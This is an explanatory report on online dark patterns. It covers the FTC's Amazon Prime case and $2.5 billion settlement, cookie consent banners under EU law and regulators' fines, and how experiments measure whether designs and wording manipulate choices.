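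Amazon staff tested clearer wording that year. They changed "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the refusal to "No Thanks" and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Fewer people joined, and the Prime division ended the project. In June 2019 a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, told the division to improve the process only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced similar changes in September 2020, but sign-ups fell again and executives reversed them within months. According to the FTC, Amazon made lasting changes only after regulators in the United States and Europe pressured it.

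Sign-ups may have fallen because clearer pages stopped people from joining by mistake, or because the pages promoted free delivery less effectively to people who would have been happy members. The cancellation survey supports the first explanation, as does a 2020 internal estimate of how many subscribers didn't know they had joined, though the public complaint omits that figure too.

Amazon's performance measures help explain its decisions. It judged the Prime division by its number of subscribers and a separate design group partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. At a meeting in 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon would give up to prevent unintended ones. The FTC later publicised remarks by staff, including that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". The repeated tests are better evidence than the remarks, because they show managers knew how many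 sign-ups clearer wording would lose and chose to return to the less clear wording.

### The ruling and the settlement

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a federal law on online subscriptions, by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms of Prime. He wrote that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on that point, Courthouse News reported. The trial on the rest of the case started five days later and ended in a settlement on its fourth day, so no jury decided whether Amazon had tricked people into joining or obstructed cancellation.

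Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion: a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), the defendants neither admit nor deny the FTC's allegations, except as specifically stated in the order.

| Stage | What the FTC alleged | What Amazon agreed to do |
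|---|---|---|
| Joining | Buttons such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started a membership | Refer to Prime on the button, as in "Join Prime", and remove the double-stacked design |
| Refusing | A small link shamed people who declined | Provide a clear option to decline, without wording such as "I don't want free shipping" |
| Price and renewal | The terms were in small print or appeared too late | Put both on every sign-up page, and disclose all material terms before taking billing details |
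| Consent | Millions of people joined without knowing it | Obtain express informed consent before charging anyone |
| Cancelling | The process was long and confusing | Provide a simple method through the same medium the customer used to join |

Under Amazon's settlement order with the FTC, cancellation must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", but the order sets no maximum number of clicks and does not forbid retention offers. If the FTC adopts a new subscription rule to replace its failed "click-to-cancel" rule, the new rule will override these requirements. The settlement lasts ten years, and the FTC dropped its case against Grandinetti, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Two other executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, pay nothing but must comply with the order for three years, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles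 with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

The refund rules treat low usage as a sign that somebody didn't want the membership. At first, Amazon automatically refunded up to $51 to people who had joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. A revised order raised the maximum to $200 and the limit to 20 benefits, and covers people who tried and failed to cancel online. Amazon had paid more than $845 million by September 2026, and the FTC expects payments to continue until April 2027. Usage is an imperfect test because somebody who joined by accident may have received Prime delivery on every later order without thinking about it.

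### Telling a useful retention offer from obstruction

Amazon rejected the FTC's account. It told Axios (*Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025) that it works hard to make both joining and cancelling "clear and simple". In a court filing quoted in B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime*, it called occasional frustrations and errors "unavoidable" in such a widely used programme. That is partly reasonable, because with tens of millions of members, even a very clear page would produce some accidental sign-ups.

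Sellers can also argue that the features critics dislike often help customers. Automatic renewal keeps insurance or online backup from lapsing when a customer forgets the renewal date. A student cancelling because of the price may welcome a student discount, and a pause suits someone who will be abroad for two months. The Iliad pages offered discounts, reminders and a pause, and on its help page Amazon promised a full refund for the current period to paying members who had not used their benefits.

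A retention rate counts both satisfied customers and those who wanted to cancel but didn't manage to. The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad, its Prime cancellation process, by the number of cancellations it prevented. Amazon's own staff found that some people left the process early because they wrongly believed they had already cancelled. Some of those who didn't finish used no Prime services in the next 30 days, though the public complaint doesn't give the percentage.

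A company could run an experiment to separate the effect of a discount from the effect of extra cancellation pages. Suppose it randomly divides 1,000 departing members into two equal groups. The first group sees a discount beside a button that cancels at once, and 60 people take the discount while 440 cancel. The second group must go through three pages of offers before cancelling. Again 60 take the discount, but only 340 cancel, and the other 100 give up partway and remain members. The discount kept 60 people in each group, and the extra pages kept another 100 in the second.

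Some of those 100 may have read about the benefits and changed their minds. The company could find out by asking them a few days later whether they still have a membership and whether they want it. It could also compare their use of the service, complaints and later cancellations with those of other members. If most of them believe they have left, or cancel as soon as they notice the next charge, the pages obstructed them. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found in experiments that making refusal harder can raise acceptance, so a high retention rate alone does not show that the pages are fair.

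Another test is whether the seller emails everyone before the first charge with the date, the amount and a link to cancel. A seller who believes automatic renewal serves customers has little reason to hide it. Amazon let members ask for a reminder, but an internal newsletter listed the lack of reminders among the reasons people kept paying for a membership they didn't know they had.

An inspector without access to company data can still time how long it takes to join and to cancel, and count the offers that appear after the customer first clearly asks to leave. One relevant discount beside a working "cancel now" button is easy to defend, but a third request to reconsider is much harder to justify, especially if the customer can't tell afterwards whether the subscription has ended.

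## How to judge a consent screen

A consent screen is a banner or dialogue that asks permission to collect or use personal data. It works much like an offer, but the user gives up data instead of money, which makes mistakes harder to notice. Somebody who joined Amazon Prime by accident could find the charge on a bank statement, but there is no charge to find after accepting tracking by accident.

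Most consent screens are about cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. Some cookies keep a shopping basket filled or a customer logged in. Others let advertising companies recognise the same browser on many sites and build a profile of the person using it. The fashion retailer Zalando, for example, shares personal data with advertising services run by Facebook, Google, Pinterest, Snapchat and TikTok, according to the think tank Bruegel.

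### What counts as consent

Two European Union laws apply to consent screens. As the consumer group Euroconsumers (2025) explains, the ePrivacy Directive covers storing or reading information on a person's device, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what companies then do with any personal data. The directive requires consent for every cookie except those needed to transmit a communication or to provide a service the user has asked for. A shop can therefore remember a basket without asking, but it needs consent to track the shopper across other sites.

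The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. It also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. An inspector can check the screen for each requirement.

| Requirement | What a good screen has | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | A refusal that costs nothing and takes no more effort than agreeing | "Accept" on the first page, with refusal on another |
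| Specific | Separate choices for separate purposes, such as advertising and visitor statistics | One switch for "advertising, analytics and other purposes" |
| Informed | The purposes and the recipients of the data, in plain words, before the choice | "To improve your experience" as the only reason |
| Unambiguous | A deliberate action, such as clicking "Accept" | A box ticked in advance, or "By continuing to browse, you agree" |
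| Easy to withdraw | A link on every page that reopens the same choices | An instruction to write to the privacy department |

In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the person read the words beside it. The case concerned an online prize draw run by the German company Planet49, whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. The court also ruled that websites must tell people how long the cookies last and whether other companies can read them.

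Neither law explicitly requires a "Refuse" button on the first page. In January 2023 a task force of European data protection authorities reported that the vast majority of those authorities considered it a breach for a page to have an accept button but no refuse button. A few disagreed because the directive doesn't mention a refuse button.

Charging people who refuse is more contentious. Some news sites and social networks offer a choice between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription. They argue that advertising pays for the free version, while critics reply that consent isn't freely given if refusing costs €10 a month. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over such a choice on Facebook and Instagram. However, it did so under the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to the largest platforms.

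### One banner taken apart

Suppose a recipe site shows visitors a banner headed "We value your privacy". The text below the heading reads "We and our partners use cookies to give you the best experience." The banner has a large green "Accept and close" button, with a "Manage options" link under it in thin grey letters. The link opens a page with five purposes, three already switched on. That page has two buttons at the bottom, a grey "Confirm my choices" and a green "Accept all".

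The opening sentences are reassuring but give visitors almost no information to base a decision on. "The best experience" could mean that the site remembers a visitor's preference for metric measurements, or that 400 companies learn which recipes the visitor reads. In *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, Santos, Rossi and colleagues (2021) examined the text of about 400 banners on popular English-language sites. They judged that 61% described their purposes too vaguely, often as improving the user's experience, and that 30% used positive framing to encourage acceptance.

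"Accept and close" combines two actions, so a visitor who only wants to close the banner may click it and give consent as well. "Manage options" is also a flawed label, because it doesn't indicate that it leads to the option to refuse.

Accepting takes one click, while refusing takes five: one to open the options, three to turn off the switches and one to confirm. Someone who gets that far may still click the green button out of habit and accept everything. The three switches fail the Planet49 test if the site treats leaving them on as consent. Some sites label such switches "legitimate interest", a separate legal ground that lets companies process some data without consent, but they still need consent to place advertising cookies.

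Colour is harder to judge. The 2023 task force declined to set a general standard for colour or contrast and recommended judging each banner individually. A green button next to an equally legible grey one is a mild nudge, but pale grey letters on white can make the refusal option almost invisible.

The last check is whether the consent screen reappears on the next visit after a refusal. If the recipe site stores an acceptance for a year but shows the screen again the day after a refusal, most visitors will eventually accept. An inspector should refuse, close the browser and return the next day without deleting any cookies. Deleting them would erase the site's record of the refusal, so a new request would not be evidence of a dark pattern.

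A fairer banner could read: "May we use cookies to show you advertising based on the sites you visit? 400 companies would receive this data." It would have equally prominent "Accept", "Refuse" and "Choose" buttons. Fewer visitors would probably accept, but the site could more justifiably treat their acceptance as consent.

Real banners often fall between these two. The cookie banner above the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release about changing the cookie rules, begins "We use cookies to improve your browsing experience". Santos and colleagues criticised this kind of phrase, but the banner then explains that the optional cookies produce anonymous statistics about visitors. The two buttons are "I accept all cookies" and "I accept only necessary cookies". The second words a refusal as an acceptance, which is slightly awkward, but it accurately describes the result and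 takes one click.

### What the experiments found

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. In the first, the researchers showed the same consent notice in different parts of the screen, and visitors responded most often when it was at the bottom left. The notice didn't block the page, so visitors could ignore it.

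Another of the experiments varied the choices and whether the notice nudged people towards accepting. When the notice listed categories of cookies with every box ticked in advance, about 30% of visitors on phones and 10% of those on computers accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did. This suggests that most people who accepted everything in the pre-ticked version did so because the boxes were already ticked. The share of people willing to be tracked may still be higher than 0.1%, since ticking several boxes takes effort and most visitors had come to shop.

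In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) gave 40 volunteers a browser extension that displayed different consent pop-ups as they browsed. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. If half of visitors accept when the first page has both buttons, nearly three quarters would accept when refusal requires a second page. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at its edge. With 40 participants, the exact sizes are uncertain, but an effect of more than 20 points from one button is large enough to take seriously.

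Other results suggest that years of banners have made many people accept automatically. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) showed 228 people requests, some with nudges towards accepting and some without. Most people accepted every request, so the nudges had little room to increase consent. In a second experiment with 255 people, they reversed the nudges. Preselecting refusal and making acceptance harder both lowered consent, but highlighting the refusal button did not.

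Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) did find that highlighting the refusal option had an effect, in a much larger experiment designed to help the French data protection authority. They randomly assigned 3,947 people in France to one of six banner designs. Their study, *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, also found that the first design people saw affected their answers to neutral banners shortly afterwards. A site with a fair banner may therefore collect consents that were influenced by an unfair banner on another site.

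Researchers have less evidence about the wording of consent banners than about their buttons. The tick-box experiments by Johnson and colleagues, and later ones like them, show that negative wording can reverse the apparent result. They don't show how many more people accept when a banner promises "the best experience" instead of mentioning advertising. A site could find out by randomly showing each visitor one of the two sentences above identical buttons.

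### How common the faults are

In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 of the most visited websites in the UK, all using one of five popular suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional box was ticked in advance.

In 2025, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues published a much larger count, *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, which covered 254,148 of the most popular websites in 31 European countries. They found consent screens on 67% of the sites, but only 15% were minimally compliant. The usual fault was a missing refusal option. The two counts covered different sites, so the rise from 11.8% to 15% is not a reliable measure of progress.

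The researchers found little evidence that regulators' guidance and fines had improved compliance. The choice of consent software mattered more, explaining 18% of the variation. Three suppliers held 37% of the market, so changing their default templates could improve thousands of banners at once.

Results in Britain have been more encouraging. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection authority, checked the country's 1,000 most visited websites and contacted those that failed. In December 2025 it reported that more than 95% now met its standards. Big sites have lawyers and reputations to protect, so the same approach might work less well with small ones.

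### What regulators have punished

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has imposed some of the largest fines over cookies.

| Company and date of decision | Fine | What the CNIL objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2021 | €150 million | One click accepted cookies on google.fr and YouTube, but refusing took several |
| Facebook, December 2021 | €60 million | Refusing took several clicks, the last on a button labelled "Accept Cookies" |
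| Microsoft, December 2022 | €60 million | Refusing took two clicks on Bing and accepting took one; Bing also placed some cookies without consent |
| Google, September 2025 | €325 million | People creating an account were steered towards personalised advertising and not clearly told that advertising cookies were a condition of using the service; the fine also covered advertisements placed among Gmail messages |
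| Shein, September 2025 | €150 million | The shopping site placed cookies before visitors chose and continued after they clicked "Refuse all"; its banners also lacked information |
| Condé Nast, November 2025 | €750,000 | The French Vanity Fair site placed cookies before visitors chose, and refusing didn't work properly |

Google added a "Reject all" button to its European banners in April 2022, a few months after its first fine in the table. A fine can evidently lead the company that pays it to change its banner, even if the 2025 count found little effect on other companies.

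The Shein and Condé Nast cases involved faults that a screenshot can't show. An inspector can check for them by opening the site in a private window and recording the stored cookies listed in the browser's developer tools before touching the banner. The inspector can then refuse, reload the page and compare the new list with the first. A new cookie may only record the refusal, but that probably doesn't explain one from an advertising company.

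In March 2025 an administrative court in Hanover ruled against a newspaper publisher whose consent banner promised an "optimal user experience" and had a button labelled "accept and close". The court found both phrases misleading. It also objected that refusing took much more effort than accepting, that the banner kept reappearing, and that it didn't use the word "consent" or show how many partners would receive data. The ruling is a useful precedent for judging a banner as a whole, since each fault might look minor on its own.

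### Should browsers answer instead?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would change several digital laws. One part would move the cookie rules from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR whenever personal data is involved. The Commission argues that this would improve enforcement by allowing fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover. A new Article 88a would also require sites to let users refuse with one click and to wait at least six months before repeating a refused request.

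EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that dividing the rules between two laws would leave people unsure which regulator to complain to. Which law applies can also determine which regulator acts. The CNIL could fine Google and Facebook directly because it was applying the ePrivacy rules. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters, often Ireland, usually leads cross-border cases.

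Article 88b of the same bill proposed letting people set their preference once in the browser, which would then signal it to every site they visited. Kill the Cookie Banner (2026), a campaign for the idea, compares this to how browsers already send sites a person's preferred language, and notes that some US states give privacy signals legal support.

The campaign claims that up to 90% of people accept tracking although only about 3% want it. This compares clicks, at the top of their range, with stated opinions, which depend on how the question was asked. The experiments still support the weaker claim that acceptance rates overstate how many people want tracking.

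Google wanted Article 88b deleted, calling it a "proven-failed architecture" in a position paper quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026). An earlier signal, Do Not Track, did fail, but websites were free to ignore it, whereas Article 88b would have obliged most of them to comply. Heer points out a weakness in the original proposal, which seemed to let publishers and media companies ignore the signal and ask anyway. Their sites are among those where people see banners most often.

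A browser signal would also move the problem of defaults from websites to browsers. A signal set to "accept" by default would fail the Planet49 test, and if the default were "refuse", advertisers could object that many users had never made a choice. A browser could avoid both problems by asking every user once, with neither answer selected. Even then, a general "yes" would hardly be specific or informed, because the user couldn't know which companies would later rely on it. A general "no" wouldn't have to be either, because the law sets no conditions for a valid refusal.

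Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that EU governments removed Article 88b from their draft on 18 June 2026. In *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"), Dachwitz (2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying. In September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked the EU to restore the article. They want signals to be binding for each company and each purpose, so that someone could allow one site's visitor statistics but refuse its advertising.

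### Fewer banners, or less tracking

The governments chose a more modest change. The position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 would keep the ePrivacy framework but exempt more cookies from consent. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists cookies needed to provide a service, measure audiences or keep devices secure. A site that uses cookies only to count its readers could then remove its banner, but the recipe site with 400 advertising partners would still need one.

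Publishers also doubt that banners will disappear. Mathilde Fiquet, an adviser to the European Publishers Council, told The Capitol Forum that the Commission's proposal kept the article that first required cookie consent. She called that article "the root of the problem". Her group's members depend heavily on targeted advertising, so for them the burden is the consent requirement itself.

EDRi instead traces the problem to advertising systems that share each visitor's data among large numbers of companies. It argues that consent requests will continue as long as those systems remain, even if the buttons are well designed. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) adds that companies turned consent into an "obstacle course" and that people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law.

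A ban on tracking for advertising would go furthest, because no wording or layout could then obtain permission for it. Sites would have to sell advertisements that match the page instead of the reader, such as saucepans on a recipe site. Publishers that earn more from targeted advertisements would lose income, and people who prefer those advertisements would lose the option. The case for a ban is strongest if no banner can explain hundreds of data recipients in the few seconds people give it. The experiments don't settle that, because they measured what people clicked more than what they understood.

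None of these changes is law yet. The European Parliament must still agree on its position on the Digital Omnibus before negotiations with the Council can start. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for consumer protection, hopes for a position in the first quarter of 2027. A parliamentary adviser, however, expects the work to run past February.

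Another proposal, COM(2026) 1110, would amend the ePrivacy Directive but may not affect consent banners, because the directive also covers marketing calls and emails. The Commission published it in November 2026 with the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would ban some repeated requests and complicated refusals. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the companion proposal as targeted changes to the Consumer Rights Directive that would reduce paperwork for traders. COM(2026) 1110 would change when a site needs a banner only if it amended Article 5(3), the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule, and neither its title nor that description mentions such a change.

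## How to measure whether a design or a phrase changes choices

An inspector can find a hidden price or a confusing button by reading a page, but measuring how many people it affects takes an experiment that compares the page with a neutral version. The neutral version should give the same facts about the same offer, with plain and equally prominent buttons for accepting and refusing. Researchers testing a phrase should change only that phrase, because if the reworded page also has a bigger button, they can't tell which change made the difference.

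Software then assigns each person to a version at random and shows them the same version if they return. The results have to include everyone assigned, even people who close the page. Otherwise a page that drives reluctant people away would seem more persuasive than it is.

Before the test starts, researchers should write down the main outcome, such as the share of visitors who start a trial. Otherwise, they can later pick whichever result looks best. Even if the wording has no effect, a researcher who checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

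Finally, researchers should contact people after the choice to find out what they think they agreed to and whether they still want it.

### The data-protection offer

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran the best-known experiments on dark patterns, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They recruited large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. Strahilevitz's slides of the same title (2022), which he presented to California's privacy regulator, describe what participants saw.

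In the first experiment, people spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. They then read that the researchers were calculating their "privacy propensity score", and all were told that they had a heightened concern about privacy. The researchers claimed to have identified them from their internet address, phone number and other details, and to have signed them up for a data protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. At the end, the researchers explained that none of this was true.

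Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of the response options. In the neutral version, they could accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (Recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". To refuse, they had to choose "Other options" and then click "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history".

The aggressive version began with the same two screens. People who refused then saw up to three more screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. Finally, they were asked to confirm their refusal on a screen where clicking "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

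| Result | Neutral | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, among people who finished | 73 of 644 (11.3%) | 155 of 600 (25.8%) | 217 of 518 (41.9%) |
| Accepted, if people who left count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Left during the offer | Not applicable | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Average rating of freedom to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

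The mild version more than doubled acceptance without causing noticeably more anger than the neutral one. The aggressive version increased acceptance further but roughly doubled the share of people who expressed anger. It affected mood only among people who declined. A company that relied on complaints to detect a problem would therefore hear mostly from customers who had managed to refuse.

Counting people who left as refusing is cautious, because on a real site that had already enrolled them, closing the page might leave them enrolled. This choice lowers the aggressive version's result by almost five points. The neutral version also involved deception, since everybody had gone through the same fake assessment. The experiment therefore measures what the response screens added to that deception and doesn't show how many people would have wanted the plan without it.

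### One result, three impressions

The mild version raised acceptance from 11.3% to 25.8%. The difference of 14.5 percentage points shows how many people the design affected, with about 145 more acceptances for every 1,000 people. Acceptance was 2.3 times as high, but a ratio can make a tiny effect look large. A rise from 0.10% to 0.23% has the same ratio and adds only 13 buyers per 10,000 visitors.

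Neither figure shows how much the result owes to chance. For that, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With acceptance rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the mild version, the interval is 14.5 ± 4.3 percentage points, or 10.2 to 18.8. The effect is clearly real, but quoting only 14.5 overstates how precisely the experiment measured it. The corresponding interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 2.9.

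That range matters for a legal rule that Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) suggested in an early draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Under the rule, a pattern would be unlawful in itself if it more than doubled acceptance compared with a neutral design. Above that point, most of the people who accepted would probably have refused the neutral version. In the mild group, this applies to about 145 of every 258 acceptances, assuming the design put off nobody who would otherwise have accepted.

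They concluded that both designs met the test, the aggressive one comfortably, although the mild one's true ratio could be slightly below two. The rule can also miss large effects on popular offers. If 60% of people accept a neutral version and 90% accept a manipulative one, the ratio is only 1.5, even though the design changed the choices of 300 people in every 1,000. The draft acknowledged that the rule would miss some harmful patterns and recommended a broader balancing test alongside it.

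### How many people a test needs

Small effects require large samples. A common rule for the number of people needed in each version is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the usual conversion rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, both as decimals. The 16 gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

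Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy, and the shop wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. It would need 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.005² = 30,400 people per version, or 60,800 in total. At 2,000 visitors a month, the test would take about two and a half years. Detecting a change of a quarter of a point would require four times as many people, or 121,600 per version.

The rule also helps to judge claims that a test "found no effect". With 1,000 people per version and the same 5% conversion rate, the shop could reliably detect only changes of about 2.8 percentage points or more. Its test could easily miss wording that raised the conversion rate from 5% to 6%, a large gain by commercial standards.

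### Which patterns worked

The mild version combined several patterns, so its result can't show which mattered. Luguri and Strahilevitz separated the patterns' effects in a second experiment, with 3,777 people, by randomly varying the words of the offer and the response buttons.

| Pattern | What people saw | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | The price in small grey type at the bottom of the page | Strong, roughly doubling acceptance |
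| Trick question | A double negative asking whether they would "prefer not to decline" | Strong |
| Obstruction | "Other options" in place of a button to decline, sometimes followed by screens with 15-second timers | Among the stronger effects |
| Social proof | A statement that 1,657 other participants had accepted | Moderate |
| Confirmshaming | A refusal that read "I don't care about protecting my data or credit history" | Moderate |
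| Scarcity | Three trial memberships left and 60 seconds to decide | No increase found |

Wording alone could therefore change choices, but the most obvious sales pressure had the least effect. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, found a similar contrast when they added dark patterns to live consumer websites. They built the test mainly for AI agents that operate a browser, but also gave the tasks to 29 people. The participants avoided confirmshaming and fake social proof, which are easier to notice and resist, more than 85% of the time, but avoided trick wording, hidden information and preselected options less than half the time.

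Urgency has worked in other tests, even though the scarcity message failed here. Koh and Seah (2023), in *Unintended consumption*, tested low-stock notices, messages about other shoppers' activity, countdown timers and limited-time messages on 195 adults. People were more likely to select products with these patterns, and the limited-time message worked best. The type of product may explain the difference, because deadlines are familiar in shops but a digital service limited to three people seems odd.

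### Why higher sales do not show manipulation

All of these results show that a design changed choices, but honest persuasion can do that too. Sales can also rise because a new version clears up a misunderstanding that had put people off. To show manipulation, an investigator needs evidence about what people understood or wanted.

Of the people who saw the trick question, 33.4% gave the answer that accepted the plan. When the researchers asked what they had done, only 16.7% of the whole group said they had accepted. Half of the acceptances therefore came from people who didn't realise they had agreed, which sales figures alone could not have shown.

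Other measures can be collected later, and each has weaknesses.

| Measure | How to collect it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ask soon afterwards what the person agreed to, what it costs and whether it renews | People forget details they understood at the time |
| Regret | Ask a few weeks later whether they would make the same choice again | People also regret purchases they fully understood |
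| Refunds | Count requests within a fixed period and record the reasons | People who haven't noticed a charge don't ask for their money back |
| Early cancellation | Count people who leave before or soon after the first full charge | Some only ever wanted the free trial, and a difficult cancellation process hides others |
| Choice after full disclosure | State every important term plainly, then offer a free way out | Some people keep what they have out of inertia |

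Even a neutral page produces some confusion and regret, so researchers should measure the difference between versions. They should calculate it from everyone who saw each version, because a persuasive page may attract less committed buyers, who cancel more often.

Suppose 40,000 people see a neutral subscription page and 2,000 buy, of whom 1,900 know that the subscription renews. Another 40,000 see a reworded page and 2,240 buy, but only 1,700 of them know. Sales are 12% higher with the reworded page, but the number of people who knowingly bought a renewing subscription is more than 10% lower. If 2,130 of the 2,240 had known, ordinary persuasion would be a more plausible explanation for the extra sales.

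Testing whether people know the terms isn't enough, because someone shamed into accepting may know exactly what they bought. Mood isn't a reliable measure either. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, people who saw the hidden-price offer were in a better mood than those who saw the neutral one, presumably because the offer looked like a better deal.

In *Testing for Manipulation*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues propose comparing people's choices with their own stated preferences. They asked 7,430 people in six countries how much money they would want for giving up data protection. Each person then chose between two entertainment packages, one that protected their data and a cheaper one that shared it with a third party. The researchers set the discount below the amount the person had asked for, so choosing the cheaper package contradicted their earlier answer. They also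 paid people ten times as much for a consistent choice as for an inconsistent one.

Among people with time to think, hiding information behind an extra click increased inconsistent choices by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Emotional messages that played on regret increased them by about an eighth of a standard deviation. For a choice between two options, those effects can't exceed roughly 13 and 6 percentage points. They are modest compared with the data-protection results, but they come closer to showing that a design led people away from what they wanted.

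The method depends on the earlier answer being a real preference. People may never have put a price on their data before, and the wording of the earlier question could have influenced their answer. They might also change their minds for a good reason. Random assignment partly addresses these problems, since people in the neutral group can be just as unsure, but it can't prove that any particular choice was a mistake.

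### Pretend money and real money

Experiments differ in how much people believe they stand to lose. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) used hypothetical purchases and found that every pattern tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse. Agreeing to a hypothetical purchase costs nothing, so such results may exaggerate the effect on real purchases.

Luguri and Strahilevitz tried to make the cost believable by claiming that they could bill participants later. But in their second experiment, raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 lowered acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Strahilevitz concludes that dark patterns matter much more than price. Zac, Huang and colleagues suspect instead that people didn't believe they would pay (*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, 2025).

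The free month is another possible explanation. Nearly three quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it, and someone who expects to cancel has little reason to care about the price. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would have done so. The experiment can't settle this because nobody was billed.

Zac and colleagues ran a more realistic test, with mixed results. They asked people in Britain to review the website of BeanStocks, an investment product they had invented. Participants then received what looked like a separate offer to invest at least £10. The neutral version had a green button to proceed to payment and an equally visible red one to reject the offer. The other versions greyed out the reject button, made refusing harder or used confirmshaming. People who accepted reached an identical payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The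 researchers disclosed the deception before anyone entered full card details.

In the final sample of 2,252 people, the greyed-out button and obstruction clearly increased the share who went on to the payment page. Once people had to commit money, the effects of obstruction and confirmshaming weakened, and the effect of obstruction was no longer statistically significant. The greyed-out button remained the most effective pattern. Dark patterns still raised payments when the researchers analysed all three together.

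The payment page gave people a second chance to refuse. Many real sellers remove that chance by storing card details, so an experiment that ends at the first click may be realistic for a one-click purchase but less so for a shop where customers type in a card number. However, when Bogliacino and colleagues added a summary that people had to confirm, it had no statistically significant effect on inconsistent choices.

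Consent experiments face a similar problem even when no money is involved. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) raises the concern that participants may share data more freely because they trust researchers to protect it.

Commercial trials avoid these doubts because customers really pay. Revealing fees late raised StubHub purchases by 14%, while the mild data-protection screens raised acceptance by 128%. The tactics and products differed, so the gap doesn't measure any exaggeration in the larger figure, but it is a good reason not to apply that figure to an ordinary shop's sales.

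### Who is more susceptible

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, less educated people accepted the plan more often than others when they saw dark patterns, but education made no significant difference to acceptance of the neutral version. After the researchers controlled for income and other characteristics, the effect of education remained only for the mild version. The aggressive version may have put so much pressure on people that education offered little protection.

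Their second experiment found a related pattern.

| Education | Accepted neutral version | Accepted with dark patterns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college or an associate's degree | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

Compared with the neutral version, dark patterns changed the choices of the least educated group most. This group accepted least often in both columns, so someone who looked only at the people exposed to dark patterns could conclude that it was the most resistant.

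Zac and colleagues found no such difference by education or income. Older people in their experiment were somewhat more susceptible to confirmshaming and the greyed-out button but less susceptible to obstruction, perhaps because they were more patient. Koh and Seah also found that older people were more susceptible, although their oldest participant was 53.

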